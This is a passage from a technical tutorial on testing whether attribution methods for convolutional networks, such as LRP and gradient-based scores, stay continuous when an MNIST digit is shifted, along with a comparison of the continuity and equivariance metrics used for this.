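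For max-pooling, however, proportional sharing does not match what the network computes. In a patch with activations $(1, 0.5)$, the second activation receives a third of the relevance, although removing it would leave the output unchanged. Winner-take-all gives it nothing, which seems better here. Winner-take-all is harder to justify with activations of $(1.01, 1.00)$, since removing the winner would lower the output by only 0.01. Proportional sharing does match average-pooling and sum-pooling, where each activation contributes to the output in proportion to its size. Montavon and colleagues recommend using these layers instead of max-pooling in networks intended to be explained with LRP.

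## How to run the translation test on a digit

The translation test slides a digit across the image and compares changes in the relevance with changes in the class score. The procedure is short:

1. Train a convolutional ReLU network on MNIST and check its accuracy on the test images.
2. Pick an image that the network labels correctly, say a "2", and fix the class to explain. Explain the output for "2" at every position, even where the network prefers another digit. Switching to a different output would change the heatmap for reasons unrelated to the attribution method.
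3. Shift the digit from left to right in small steps, filling the vacated pixels with the background value.
4. At each position, record $f(x)$ and compute $R(x)$ afresh with every method.
5. Cut the image into four quadrants and add up the relevance in each. Clockwise from the top left, call the sums $R_1$, $R_2$, $R_3$ and $R_4$.
6. For each method, plot $f(x)$ and the four sums against the position.

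You can also use the same sums to check the code. At every position, they should add up to $f(x)$ for LRP, $f(x)$ minus the contribution of the biases for gradient × input, and the squared length of the gradient for sensitivity analysis.

### The original plot and a replication

Montavon and colleagues ran the test on a "2" with their MNIST network. The class score varied relatively little as the digit moved, but the relevance from sensitivity analysis and gradient × input varied strongly. Only deep Taylor LRP gave what they call "reasonably continuous explanations".

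The tutorial's evidence is a plot of one digit. The tutorial defines the continuity score but reports no value for this network, and its text doesn't give the range of the shifts or the step size. The plot is therefore enough to rank the methods for that digit and network, but not to estimate how large the difference is or how often it occurs.

The public repository *Understanding NN* has TensorFlow notebooks that follow the tutorial, including one for this test. Its convolutional network has 3 × 3 filters and 2 × 2 pooling, and reached a test accuracy of 99.35% after 15 epochs. The notebook takes a "2" from the training set and shifts it by −20 to +20 pixels in one-pixel steps, giving 41 positions. Each quadrant measures 14 × 14 pixels. The notebook reports the same result as the tutorial, with frequent jumps for both gradient methods and a continuous explanation from deep Taylor LRP. It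 plots only the "2", but it also computes the relevance for one image of each of the other nine digits, and changing a single variable would plot any of those instead.

The code contains a mistake that makes sensitivity analysis look worse than it is. It squares the partial derivatives when it defines the sensitivity scores, and then squares the results again before adding them up. The plotted curves are therefore sums of fourth powers:

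$$\sum_{i} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^4 \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{i} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2.$$

If every derivative in a quadrant doubles from one position to the next, the correct curve rises by a factor of 4 and the plotted one by a factor of 16. The second squaring can also make the plotted curve spike when the gradient is concentrated on fewer pixels, even if the gradient's length stays the same. For example, four pixels with a derivative of 1 and a single pixel with a derivative of 2 both have a correct sum of 4, but the notebook gives 4 for the first and 16 for the second.

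Deleting the second squaring fixes this. The jumps would remain, because a derivative that changes abruptly in size still does when squared once, but the peaks would be lower relative to the rest of the curve. The code also halves the sensitivity sums to fit them on the plot, which doesn't change the curve's shape. Neither step affects gradient × input, so the notebook's result for that method stands.

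### How to read the curves

Relevance should move between the quadrants as the digit does. Suppose that the relevance of a "2" adds up to 10, with 6 in the top half of the image and 4 in the bottom half, spread evenly over the 20 columns of the digit's box. If the heatmap simply travelled with the digit, the curves would pass through these values:

| Shift in pixels | $f(x)$ | $R_1$ (top left) | $R_2$ (top right) | $R_3$ (bottom right) | $R_4$ (bottom left) |
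|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 10 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| +4 | 10 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

It is fine for all four relevance curves to slope while $f(x)$ is flat. Flat relevance curves would be more worrying, because they would mean the relevance had stayed in place when the digit moved. Samek and colleagues observed the same kind of adjustment when they compared slightly rotated versions of a digit. The LRP heatmap highlighted the relevant parts of the rotated strokes.

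A jump in the relevance while $f(x)$ stays steady is the warning sign. In the example, $R_2$ should rise by 0.3 with every pixel, from 3.3 at a shift of +1 to 3.6 at +2. If it fell to 1 while $f(x)$ stayed at 10, the method would be giving very different explanations for nearly the same output. If $f(x)$ also jumps, the relevance should change too, so its jump is not evidence against the method.

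A steep curve isn't necessarily a fault either. When most of the relevance lies on a vertical stroke two pixels wide, nearly all of it crosses the midline of the image in two steps. The sums $R_1 + R_2$ and $R_3 + R_4$ help to recognise this case. A horizontal shift moves relevance from left to right but not from top to bottom, so both sums stay constant if the heatmap only moves with the digit. A sudden change in either sum means that the explanation has changed in some other way. A slow drift is less suspicious, since the network may rely on slightly different parts of the digit at different positions.

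### Whole pixels or fractions of a pixel

Shifting a digit by one pixel is a large change by the L2 distance that the continuity score uses, even though it looks tiny. Take a vertical stroke that is 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, with ink at 1 and background at 0. Moving it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels off and 20 others on, so the distance is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$. Erasing the stroke changes only 20 pixels, a distance of $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, so the original image is closer to a blank one than to the shifted copy. For a stroke three pixels wide, the shift distance is still 6.3, but the erasure distance is 7.7. The soft grey edges of real MNIST strokes reduce these numbers somewhat.

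Going by Hanin and Rolnick's measurements, a whole-pixel step can be hundreds of times longer than the distance to the nearest border between linear regions. Even a continuous method's explanation may change a lot over such a step, so you can't tell a jump from a steep slope in a plot with whole-pixel steps. The notebook's curves show that the gradient explanations vary much more than the LRP explanation, but they don't by themselves show a discontinuity. The argument that gradients jump in ReLU networks comes from the mathematics.

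Smaller steps require interpolation. Let $S(x)$ be the image shifted by one whole pixel. With linear interpolation, a shift by the fraction $t$ of a pixel gives

$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x + t\,S(x), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Suppose that $R_2$ falls by 2 over a one-pixel shift, measured in ten equal steps along the straight line between the two images. If it falls evenly, each step accounts for about 0.2. If it falls in a single jump, nearly all of the drop happens in one step, and the drop stays that large when the steps are made smaller. Sensitivity scores are constant within a linear region, so on a fine enough scale their curve consists entirely of flat stretches and jumps. At a coarser scale, many small jumps in a row can look like a slope.

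Whole-pixel shifts have the advantage of creating no new grey values, so every image is an exact copy of the digit in another place. Fractional shifts need interpolation, which blurs the digit. Halfway between two positions, a stroke one pixel wide becomes two columns at half brightness. The network may respond to this blur as well as to the movement. Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, takes the shift length as a whole number of pixels. Its default is 10, which is half the width of the digit's box and far too coarse for these curves.

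It makes sense to start with whole-pixel steps, which give a readable overview, and then interpolate only between positions where a curve changes suspiciously. The fine plot should also include $f(x)$, to show whether the blur from interpolation affects the output.

### Edges and empty space

The blank margin beside the digit's box is only about four pixels wide, so a longer shift may push ink off the image. At a shift of 20 pixels, only about four of the box's 20 columns remain. Most of the notebook's 41 positions therefore show a cropped digit, and only the nine from −4 to +4 are sure to test movement alone, or a few more if the digit is narrow. At larger shifts, the changes reflect both movement and lost strokes. A fragment of a "2" may be unrecognizable, and its score may fall below zero, where deep Taylor LRP is no longer guaranteed to be continuous.

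A larger canvas avoids the cropping. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, added six rows or columns of zeros to every side of the MNIST images and trained their networks on the resulting 40 × 40 images, which leave about ten pixels on either side of the digit. However, the test then applies to a different network from one trained on the usual 28 × 28 images. If an existing network accepts only the standard size, a short range of shifts is safer.

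In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) used a third option for small colour photographs, circular shifting, in which pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. He made the network's convolutions wrap around in the same way, so no information is lost and any uneven response must come from the network rather than the edge. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, he instead took shifted crops from a bigger image, which is closer to how people normally train and test such networks. On a digit, circular shifting and filling with black produce the same images until ink reaches the edge. After that, circular shifting moves part of the "2" to the opposite side of the image, which is hardly better than cropping it.

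The fill value has to match the background. In Bach and colleagues' version of MNIST, the background is −1, so filling the vacated columns with 0 would add a grey bar beside the digit. Quantus therefore has the user choose the value. Padding inside the network can cause a similar problem, since convolution layers usually surround their input with zeros. If the background is 0, the padding matches it in the first layer. In later layers it may not, because units with positive biases are active on blank background while the padding is still zero. Montavon and colleagues warn that LRP heatmaps can be unreliable when a network with border-padded convolutions runs directly on an image larger than its usual input. Moving a digit towards the edge brings it close to the same padding, which is another reason to prefer a wide margin.

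The test also needs a rule for positions where the network no longer predicts "2". *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions*, part of the Quantus documentation, demonstrates an option that returns no value for a robustness metric when the perturbation changes the prediction. This avoids penalising a method because its explanation changed with the prediction. But it also removes the positions where the classifier is least certain, which may be the ones that users of the explanations care about most. On a plot, it is better to shade these positions than to delete them.

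### The score before or after softmax

Users see the probability after softmax, which depends on the scores of all ten classes. A digit's score before softmax can rise without raising its probability, because adding the same amount to all ten scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

For this test, the score before softmax is usually a better choice than the probability, which flattens out near 1 and can make the output look steadier than it is. With only two classes, for example, halving the score lead of "2" over the other class from 10 to 5 lowers its probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993. That drop is barely visible on a plot from 0 to 1, so any change in the relevance would seem to occur without a change in the output.

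Softmax also distorts the gradient. If $m$ is the lead over the rival and $p$ the probability of "2", then

$$\nabla p = p\,(1 - p)\,\nabla m.$$

The factor in front of $\nabla m$ is about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$ and 0.09 at $p = 0.9$. If $\nabla m$ is the same at both positions, the gradient of the probability is therefore about 90 times longer where $p = 0.9$. Sensitivity analysis squares the gradient, so its scores rise by a factor of about 8,100. Sliding a digit from a position where $p$ is almost 1 to one where it is somewhat lower could therefore produce a large peak that is mostly unrelated to borders between linear regions.

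The score before softmax also keeps the network piecewise linear and suits LRP, which divides up a class score. *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2022), which applies LRP to networks that recognise generated images, likewise starts from the outputs before softmax. The plot of $f(x)$ should use the same score as the explanation, so that a reader can tell whether the relevance changed along with the quantity it explains.

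### Quadrants or pixels, raw or normalised

Summing relevance over quadrants gives four curves, which fit on one plot, instead of 784 pixel curves. Summing over a region is also legitimate for all three methods, because each divides a total among the pixels. But the sums hide any reshuffling within a quadrant. If the relevances of two neighbouring pixels in a quadrant change from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3, their sum is still 4, although the L1 change is 4. For gradient × input, positive and negative scores can also cancel, so a quadrant with large scores of both signs may appear to have little relevance.

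The four sums can understate the change in the pixel scores but can't overstate it, since adding scores can cancel differences but not create them. A large jump in a quadrant curve therefore means a jump at least as large in the heatmap, but a smooth curve doesn't show that the heatmap is smooth.

Single pixels have the opposite problem, because the relevance of a fixed pixel rises when a stroke moves onto it and falls when the stroke moves off, even if the explanation is perfect. Numerical scores correct for this by shifting the heatmap back before comparing it. For a plot, looking at a few complete heatmaps as well is enough. The notebook draws the LRP heatmap at shifts of −5, −2, +1, +4 and +7 pixels. Heatmaps at the same shifts for sensitivity analysis and gradient × input would have made the comparison more convincing.

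The remaining choice is whether to normalise the relevance. Raw values keep the link to the output. If $f(x)$ and all four LRP curves fall by half, the proportions of the explanation haven't changed, and there is only less relevance to distribute. Quantus leaves both normalisation and absolute values off by default in Max-Sensitivity, another of its robustness metrics. But the heights of raw curves aren't comparable between sensitivity analysis, which measures squared derivatives, and the other two methods, which measure parts of the class score.

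Dividing the relevance at each position by its total puts all methods on the same scale but can introduce jumps. For example, if gradient × input assigns +5.0 and −4.9 to two quadrants and 0 to the others, the total is 0.1 and the normalised values are 50 and −49. If the first quadrant then rises to 5.1, the total doubles to 0.2 and the normalised values become 25.5 and −24.5, so a 2% change in one quadrant roughly halves both. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids this, but it also removes real changes in the total, which for sensitivity analysis are part of the instability under test. The simplest compromise is to divide all of a method's curves by one constant, such as the average total of absolute relevance over all positions, which makes the plots comparable without changing the shape of any curve.

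*Helper Functions*, a guide to evaluation metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), treats normalisation as a separate setting from the perturbation. It also notes that the choice of perturbation can significantly affect both the results and their interpretation. A translation plot should therefore come with the step size, range, fill value, output and normalisation.

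### When the classifier itself responds unevenly

The relevance curves are judged against a steady $f(x)$, but convolutional networks often respond unevenly to shifts. Mouton and colleagues cite work by Azulay and Weiss in which moving an image by one pixel severely changed the confidence of three well-known photo classifiers. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) summarises their explanation, which is that the networks reduce the resolution without first removing detail too fine for the coarser grid, and that layers with a stride sample a shifted image at different points.

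A convolution that moves its filter one pixel at a time is equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. A stride of 2 breaks this property because it skips every other position. Zhang gives the example of max-pooling the signal [0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1] over pairs with a stride of 2, which produces [0,1,0,1]. Shifting the signal by one place changes which values are paired, so the result becomes [1,1,1,1] and the pattern is lost.

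After two layers with a stride of 2, equivariance holds only for shifts by multiples of four pixels. Such a shift moves the feature maps by whole cells, apart from effects at the edge, while shifts of one, two or three pixels can change their contents. A ripple that repeats every two or four positions therefore suggests that pooling is the cause. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes such a pattern in photo classifiers, whose accuracy peaks at shifts that match the pooling stride and dips in between. If $f(x)$ ripples in this way, a relevance curve that ripples with it may faithfully reflect the classifier's uneven response.

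On average, stride seems to make a digit network's outputs more stable under translation. Mouton and colleagues trained MNIST networks with total strides of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and used cosine similarity to compare the ten outputs for each image before and after random shifts. The outputs stayed substantially more similar in the networks with stride than in the one without. Stride shrinks the movement, since a shift of four pixels becomes a shift of one cell after a total stride of 4. It also loses information, but only a little on digits, because neighbouring pixels are so alike.

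The trade-off was different on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Going from no stride to a total stride of 2 lowered the similarity from 0.630 to 0.554 with 2 × 2 pooling, but raised it from 0.618 to 0.731 with 5 × 5 pooling, which smooths the image more. Montavon and colleagues found a relatively steady score for their "2", which fits these results but may not carry over to photographs. The MNIST figures are also averages over many images and shifts, so the curve for a single digit can fluctuate.

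All the attribution methods explain the same network at the same positions, so an uneven classifier doesn't invalidate a comparison between them, but it does make smoothness hard to compare between networks. Stride can also leave marks directly on the heatmaps, as Montavon and colleagues observed for LRP with a large stride in the first convolution layer.

Changing the network can make $f(x)$ steadier. Zhang blurs the feature map between taking the maximum and skipping positions. In his example, the two results become [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] and [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75], which are closer together but still different. With the blur, a ResNet50 gave two shifted copies of an ImageNet image the same label 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points more often, depending on the filter, and its accuracy rose slightly. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) argues that this makes outputs more stable without making the network truly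 equivariant.

Chaman and colleagues went further with adaptive polyphase sampling, which *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) describes. A stride of 2 in both directions can keep any of four grids of positions, and their method selects one by a criterion such as the largest energy. The selection follows the image when it moves by whole pixels. But the method switches abruptly between grids, so when two are almost tied, a tiny change to the image can change the selection and make $f(x)$ jump. The continuity test assumes that $f(x)$ is continuous, so it is poorly suited to this network.

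Stability under whole-pixel shifts doesn't guarantee stability under the interpolated ones either. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) explains that layers equivariant to whole-pixel shifts are equivariant to all translations only if they aren't prone to aliasing, the false coarse patterns that result when a grid is too coarse for the detail in a signal. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measures how often an image classifier keeps its prediction after a random shift:

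| Network | Whole-pixel shifts | Half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| With adaptive polyphase sampling | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Designed to avoid aliasing | 99.2% | 98.7% |

These ImageNet results are for a vision transformer, whose architecture differs considerably from a small digit classifier's. But they show why $f(x)$ needs checking again on the interpolated images, even if it was flat at the whole-pixel positions.

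## How to turn the translation curves into a continuity score

Translation curves show where an explanation changes, but comparing many digits or methods takes a number. Montavon and colleagues use the strongest variation of the explanation over the input domain:

$$\max_{x \neq x'} \frac{\|R(x)-R(x')\|_1}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

Because this is a maximum, one bad pair of images is enough to give a method a high score.

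As an example, suppose a digit moves three pixels to the right, and two methods each distribute a total relevance of 10 over the four quadrants:

| Shift in pixels | $R_1, R_2, R_3, R_4$, smooth method | $R_1, R_2, R_3, R_4$, jumpy method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0, 3.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 3.0, 3.0, 2.0, 2.0 |
| +1 | 2.7, 3.3, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.7, 3.3, 2.2, 1.8 |
| +2 | 2.4, 3.6, 2.4, 1.6 | 4.4, 1.0, 3.0, 1.6 |
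| +3 | 2.1, 3.9, 2.6, 1.4 | 2.1, 3.9, 2.6, 1.4 |

As long as the whole digit stays inside the image, every one-pixel shift produces the same distance between neighbouring images, because their difference is the same pattern in a new place. Suppose that distance is 6, and that shifts of two and three pixels produce distances of 9 and 11. The distance grows more slowly than the shift because strokes that no longer overlap can't get any further apart by this measure.

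| Pair of shifts | Input distance | Change and ratio, smooth method | Change and ratio, jumpy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and +1 | 6 | 1.0, 0.17 | 1.0, 0.17 |
| +1 and +2 | 6 | 1.0, 0.17 | 5.0, 0.83 |
| +2 and +3 | 6 | 1.0, 0.17 | 5.8, 0.97 |
| 0 and +2 | 9 | 2.0, 0.22 | 4.8, 0.53 |
| +1 and +3 | 9 | 2.0, 0.22 | 2.0, 0.22 |
| 0 and +3 | 11 | 3.0, 0.27 | 3.0, 0.27 |

The smooth method scores 0.27 and the jumpy one 0.97. The smooth method's highest ratio comes from the two positions furthest apart, where the digit has simply moved a long way. If the aim is to find jumps, comparing only neighbouring positions is better, and gives 0.17 and 0.97. Ratios computed from all 784 pixels would be at least as high as these.

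### Three problems with the raw score

If an explanation jumps, the true maximum is infinite, as in the two-input example, so a finite score reflects the step size. Suppose that 4.0 of the jumpy method's change between +1 and +2 happens in a single jump and the other 1.0 builds up evenly. Interpolating along the straight line between the two images then gives:

| Steps per pixel | Step length | Largest change and ratio, smooth method | Largest change and ratio, jumpy method |
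|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.0, 0.17 | 5.0, 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.17 | 4.1, 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.01, 0.17 | 4.01, 67 |

The smooth method's ratio stays the same, while the jumpy method's ratio grows almost tenfold with each refinement. The largest change per step is also worth reporting. It shrinks towards zero for the smooth method and towards 4.0, the size of the jump, for the jumpy method.

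In a real network, the ratio starts to grow this way only once the steps are shorter than the gaps between the borders of linear regions. Based on Hanin and Rolnick's measurements, that could take a thousand or more steps per pixel, which is practical for one suspicious interval but requires a lot of computation for a whole test set.

The second problem is that the score depends on the scale of the relevance values, so multiplying them all by 10 multiplies the score by 10. Doubling the weights and biases of the output layer doesn't change any predicted label, but it doubles the relevance from gradient × input and LRP and quadruples the relevance from sensitivity analysis.

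The units of the pixels matter even more. If we adapt the first layer of a network for pixels from 0 to 1 so that the network gives the same outputs for pixels from 0 to 255, all input distances become 255 times longer. The scores of gradient × input and LRP therefore fall by a factor of 255. For sensitivity analysis, the squared derivatives also shrink by a factor of $255^2$, so its score falls by a factor of $255^3$, or about 16.6 million. Raw scores therefore can't be used to rank sensitivity analysis against the other two methods.

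Any finite set of pairs gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. Adding digits can raise the score but never lower it, so all methods must be tested on the same pairs. If 1% of neighbouring positions have a large jump between them, a run of 41 positions has about a two-in-three chance of missing all the jumps.

DFKI describes the mean as the most natural way to combine results from many inputs, and the worst case as an alternative for measuring robustness. It makes sense to report both here because the mean, unlike the worst case, doesn't keep rising as the sample grows, but it can hide a rare, large jump.

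### What normalising fixes and what it hides

The obvious remedy for the scale problem is to divide each heatmap by its total absolute relevance:

$$\bar R(x) = \frac{R(x)}{\|R(x)\|_1}.$$

Normalising the heatmaps cancels constant factors and limits the L1 change between two heatmaps to at most 2. But it also hides changes in the total. If the gradient doubles in length from one position to the next without changing direction, every sensitivity score quadruples, yet the normalised heatmaps are identical and the method appears perfectly stable.

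Normalising can also magnify tiny differences. For the earlier function $f(x) = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 + 1)$, the raw ratio between $(0.01, 0)$ and $(0, 0.01)$ was 1.41 for gradient × input and 143 for deep Taylor LRP. After normalising, the attributions from both methods change from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, which gives each a ratio of 141. Normalising therefore hides a hundredfold difference between the methods that the test should have found.

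Dividing by one constant per method, as for the plotted curves, largely avoids both problems.

Min-max scaling, which DFKI lists as a widely used alternative, maps the lowest relevance in a heatmap to 0 and the highest to 1. It works poorly for this test because a single pixel can set the scale. If the lowest value is 0 and the highest doubles, all the other pixels appear to lose half their relevance. DFKI also lists dividing by the square root of the average squared relevance, which is more robust to outliers.

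### Scores that came later

DFKI groups the later scores under "neighborhood continuity" and says they differ mainly in which inputs count as similar. Some include inputs within a fixed distance, some use the nearest neighbours in the dataset, and some include only inputs with the same predicted label.

The local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, fixes the image $x$ and searches a small ball $B_\epsilon(x)$ of radius $\epsilon$ around it:

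$$L(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \frac{\|R(x)-R(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

This is the tutorial's ratio restricted to one neighbourhood, with the L2 norm in the numerator as well. It gives each image its own score, so one can see which digits have unstable explanations. Its values aren't comparable with the tutorial's, because the L1 norm of a change in 784 pixels can be up to 28 times its L2 norm. It also has the same problem with jumps. According to the documentation of Captum, an open-source attribution library, a discontinuous explanation can make this measure unbounded. Another library, tint, includes a sampled version with a default radius of 0.02. Sampling always returns a finite number, even when the true value is infinite.

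Max-sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues in 2019, drops the division by the input distance and fixes a radius $r$ instead:

$$S_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|R(x)-R(x')\|.$$

A jump now contributes its own size rather than an infinite ratio, so the score stays finite as long as the relevance does. Captum's documentation describes it as more robust and easier to estimate than the Lipschitz measure. But the score still scales with the relevance and depends strongly on the radius. By default, Captum draws samples in which every pixel changes by at most 0.02, while Quantus uses 200 samples and a noise bound of 0.2, so the two libraries can give very different values for the same heatmaps. Since 200 random directions cover little of a 784-dimensional space, this score is also only a lower bound.

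Agarwal and colleagues introduced relative input stability in 2022. It compares percentage changes instead of absolute ones:

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{R(x)-R(x')}{R(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}.$$

The divisions inside the norms are pixel by pixel, $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Rescaling the relevance or changing the pixel units does not affect the result, except through $\epsilon_{\min}$. Two related scores replace the input distance with the distance between the network's internal activations or between its outputs. They penalize a large change in the explanation less if the activations or outputs also changed a lot.

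The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows how the three scores treat a jump. The table compares $(1.01, 1.00)$ with $(1.00, 1.01)$, and then a pair half as far apart, using L2 norms. It gives the value for each pair, before any maximum is taken over pairs.

| Score | Gradient × input | At half the gap | Deep Taylor LRP | At half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 101 | 201 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
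| Max-sensitivity | 1.43 | 1.42 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Relative input stability | undefined | undefined | 1.99 | 2.00 |

Relative input stability is usually undefined for gradient × input on MNIST. The measure divides by both pixel values and relevances, but most pixels are 0, and gradient × input gives those pixels a relevance of zero. Software can add small constants to both divisors, but the constants then largely determine the result. Even when nothing is exactly zero, a blank pixel whose relevance rises from 0.001 to 0.1 counts as a 99-fold change, while an ink pixel whose relevance falls from 1 to 0.5 counts as a change of one half. For digits on a background of 0, max-sensitivity divided by a constant for each method is easier to interpret.

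### Noise is a different test from translation

Later continuity scores are usually computed on similar inputs made by adding small random noise. The noise doesn't move the digit, so the ideal heatmap stays in place, and any change counts against the method unless the network itself has responded to the noise. The ideal heatmap does have to change when the digit moves.

L2 distances are also misleading about how visible a change is. Uniform noise of up to ±0.02 per pixel typically moves a 28 × 28 image by about 0.32, and noise of up to ±0.2 moves it by about 3.2. The stronger noise is visible as speckle, but its L2 distance is only about half that of the one-pixel shift in the example above, which most people would hardly notice. A method can be stable under noise and unstable under translation, or the reverse, so a noise score can't replace a translation score. Quantus has separate functions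 for horizontal and vertical translation, rotation, Gaussian noise and uniform noise.

Noise also causes a problem for deep Taylor LRP on digits. It pushes some background pixels below 0, but the rule for pixels assumes that every value lies within the allowed intensity range. Outside this range, the pixels' contributions can turn negative and the denominator can get close to zero. Clipping the noisy image to the allowed range prevents this, but makes the background brighter on average.

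### Does the heatmap move with the digit?

An attribution method is equivariant to a shift if the heatmap of the shifted digit is the shifted heatmap of the original. With $S$ for a shift of one pixel, applied to the image or to its heatmap, one way to measure the error is

$$E(x) = \frac{\|R(S(x)) - S(R(x))\|_1}{\|R(x)\|_1}.$$

An error of 0 means that the heatmap moved exactly with the digit. We can compare this error with the continuity ratio using the vertical stroke from the previous section, which is 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. Shifting the stroke by one pixel changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 6.3. The heatmap has a total relevance of 10, all on the stroke.

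| What the heatmap does | Continuity ratio, pixel by pixel | Equivariance error |
|---|---|---|
| Moves with the stroke | 3.2 | 0 |
| Stays in the old place | 0 | 2 |
| Moves with the stroke, but all relevance goes from its top half to its bottom half | 3.2 | 2 |

The continuity ratio is best for the heatmap that fails to follow the digit, and it doesn't distinguish the ideal heatmap from one that has switched to entirely different evidence. The tutorial's plot, however, uses quadrant sums, which are less sensitive to small movements. As long as the stroke stays on one side of the midline, the ideal heatmap leaves the sums unchanged, while the third heatmap changes them a lot. But the formula applies to pixels, and for whole-pixel shifts it is better to measure equivariance. This doesn't require dividing by an input distance or interpolating images, and the result doesn't depend on the scale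 of the relevance.

Montavon and colleagues come close to measuring it in a trick for cleaning up LRP heatmaps. They explain several copies of an image, each translated by a few pixels, shift the heatmaps back and average them:

$$R^\star(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal T} \tau^{-1}\big(R(\tau(x))\big),$$

where $\mathcal T$ is the set of translations. If the method were equivariant, all the shifted-back heatmaps would be identical and averaging would change nothing. The spread among them is therefore another measure of the error, and anyone who uses the trick gets it almost for free.

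Crabbé and van der Schaar developed the general version in 2023. They consider networks whose output is invariant under a group of symmetries, such as shifts of an image or reorderings of a set. Feature scores for such a network should be equivariant, while explanations that aren't tied to positions, such as a list of influential training examples, should be invariant. Their equivariance metric averages a similarity measure $s$ over the group $G$:

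$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s\big(R(g x),\ g R(x)\big).$$

They proved guarantees for some popular methods, measured the scores in experiments on several kinds of data and symmetry groups, and drew five guidelines from the results.

For gradient methods, a guarantee of this kind takes one line. Suppose that $f(S(x)) = f(x)$ for every image, and that $S$ only rearranges pixels, as a circular shift does. Differentiating both sides gives

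$$\nabla f(S(x)) = S\big(\nabla f(x)\big),$$

so the gradient moves exactly with the digit. Squaring it or multiplying it by the input doesn't change that. On a perfectly shift-invariant network, sensitivity analysis and gradient × input would both have an equivariance error of zero, even though their scores still jump under small noise.

Montavon and colleagues saw strong variations in the gradient methods while the class score stayed fairly steady. This is consistent with the guarantee, which requires exact invariance. If $f(S(x))$ and $f(x)$ differ only slightly, the difference can still have a large gradient, just as a low ripple can have steep sides. Ordinary digit networks are at best approximately invariant because of their strides, padding and fully connected layers. For gradient methods, the test therefore mostly measures how strongly they amplify the network's small departures from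 invariance.

LRP depends on the network's structure as well as its function, so an invariant output doesn't guarantee that the relevance scores move with the inputs. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ doesn't change when the inputs swap places. In the three-unit network, deep Taylor LRP gives $(1.5, 0.5)$ at $(2, 1)$ and $(0.5, 1.5)$ at $(1, 2)$, so the scores swap with the inputs. In the two-unit network that computes the same function, it gives $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$, which are not swapped versions of each other. Gradient × input gives $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ in both networks. The layers of a convolutional network treat most positions alike, which helps LRP scores move with the input, but a fully connected layer on top can break the symmetry.

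An equivariance error doesn't always come from the attribution method, because the network may rely on different strokes at different positions. Listing the error next to the change in $f(x)$ helps tell the two causes apart, but they are hard to separate completely because $f(x)$ can stay steady while the network relies on different strokes.

### One name for different quantities

In *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Nigri, Ziviani and colleagues (2020) used the tutorial's two properties to compare explanations of brain scans. Their baseline was the occlusion test, which blanks out one small cube of the scan at a time and records how the prediction changes. They considered it unsuitable because missing brain tissue is itself a sign of the disease. Their own swap test copies each cube into a reference scan from the opposite group and records the predicted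 probability of Alzheimer's.

They describe their continuity measure as the L2 norm between the heatmaps of an original and a slightly perturbed scan, but the formula they print is the tutorial's ratio, which uses an L1 norm and divides by the input distance. They seem to have computed the L2 norm, because their reference value of 30.596 is the average L2 distance between heatmaps of different scans, and comparing it with a ratio would make little sense. They also averaged over 50 random scans instead of taking a maximum over all of them.

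| Network | Swap test | Occlusion test |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2D | 16.861 | 30.361 |
| VGG16, 2D | 17.431 | 24.928 |
| AlexNet, 3D | 16.035 | 37.887 |
| VGG16, 3D | 15.492 | 41.879 |

Nigri and colleagues conclude that the swap test is continuous and the occlusion test isn't. The swap test clearly did better, but its heatmaps still changed by 51–57% of the typical distance between two different scans, which is a lot for a small perturbation. Some of that change may be chance, because the swap test picks its reference scans at random, and a new draw would change the heatmap even without a perturbation. The single reference value is also a weakness, because a method that produces larger numbers will have larger distances regardless of its stability.

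A separate reference value for each method would fix this, and the idea transfers well to digits. One could shift the heatmaps of the same "2" at neighbouring positions back into alignment, then divide the average distance between them by the average distance between heatmaps of different "2"s. This ratio does not depend on the scale of the relevance, and a value near 1 means that moving the digit changes the explanation about as much as replacing it with another "2".

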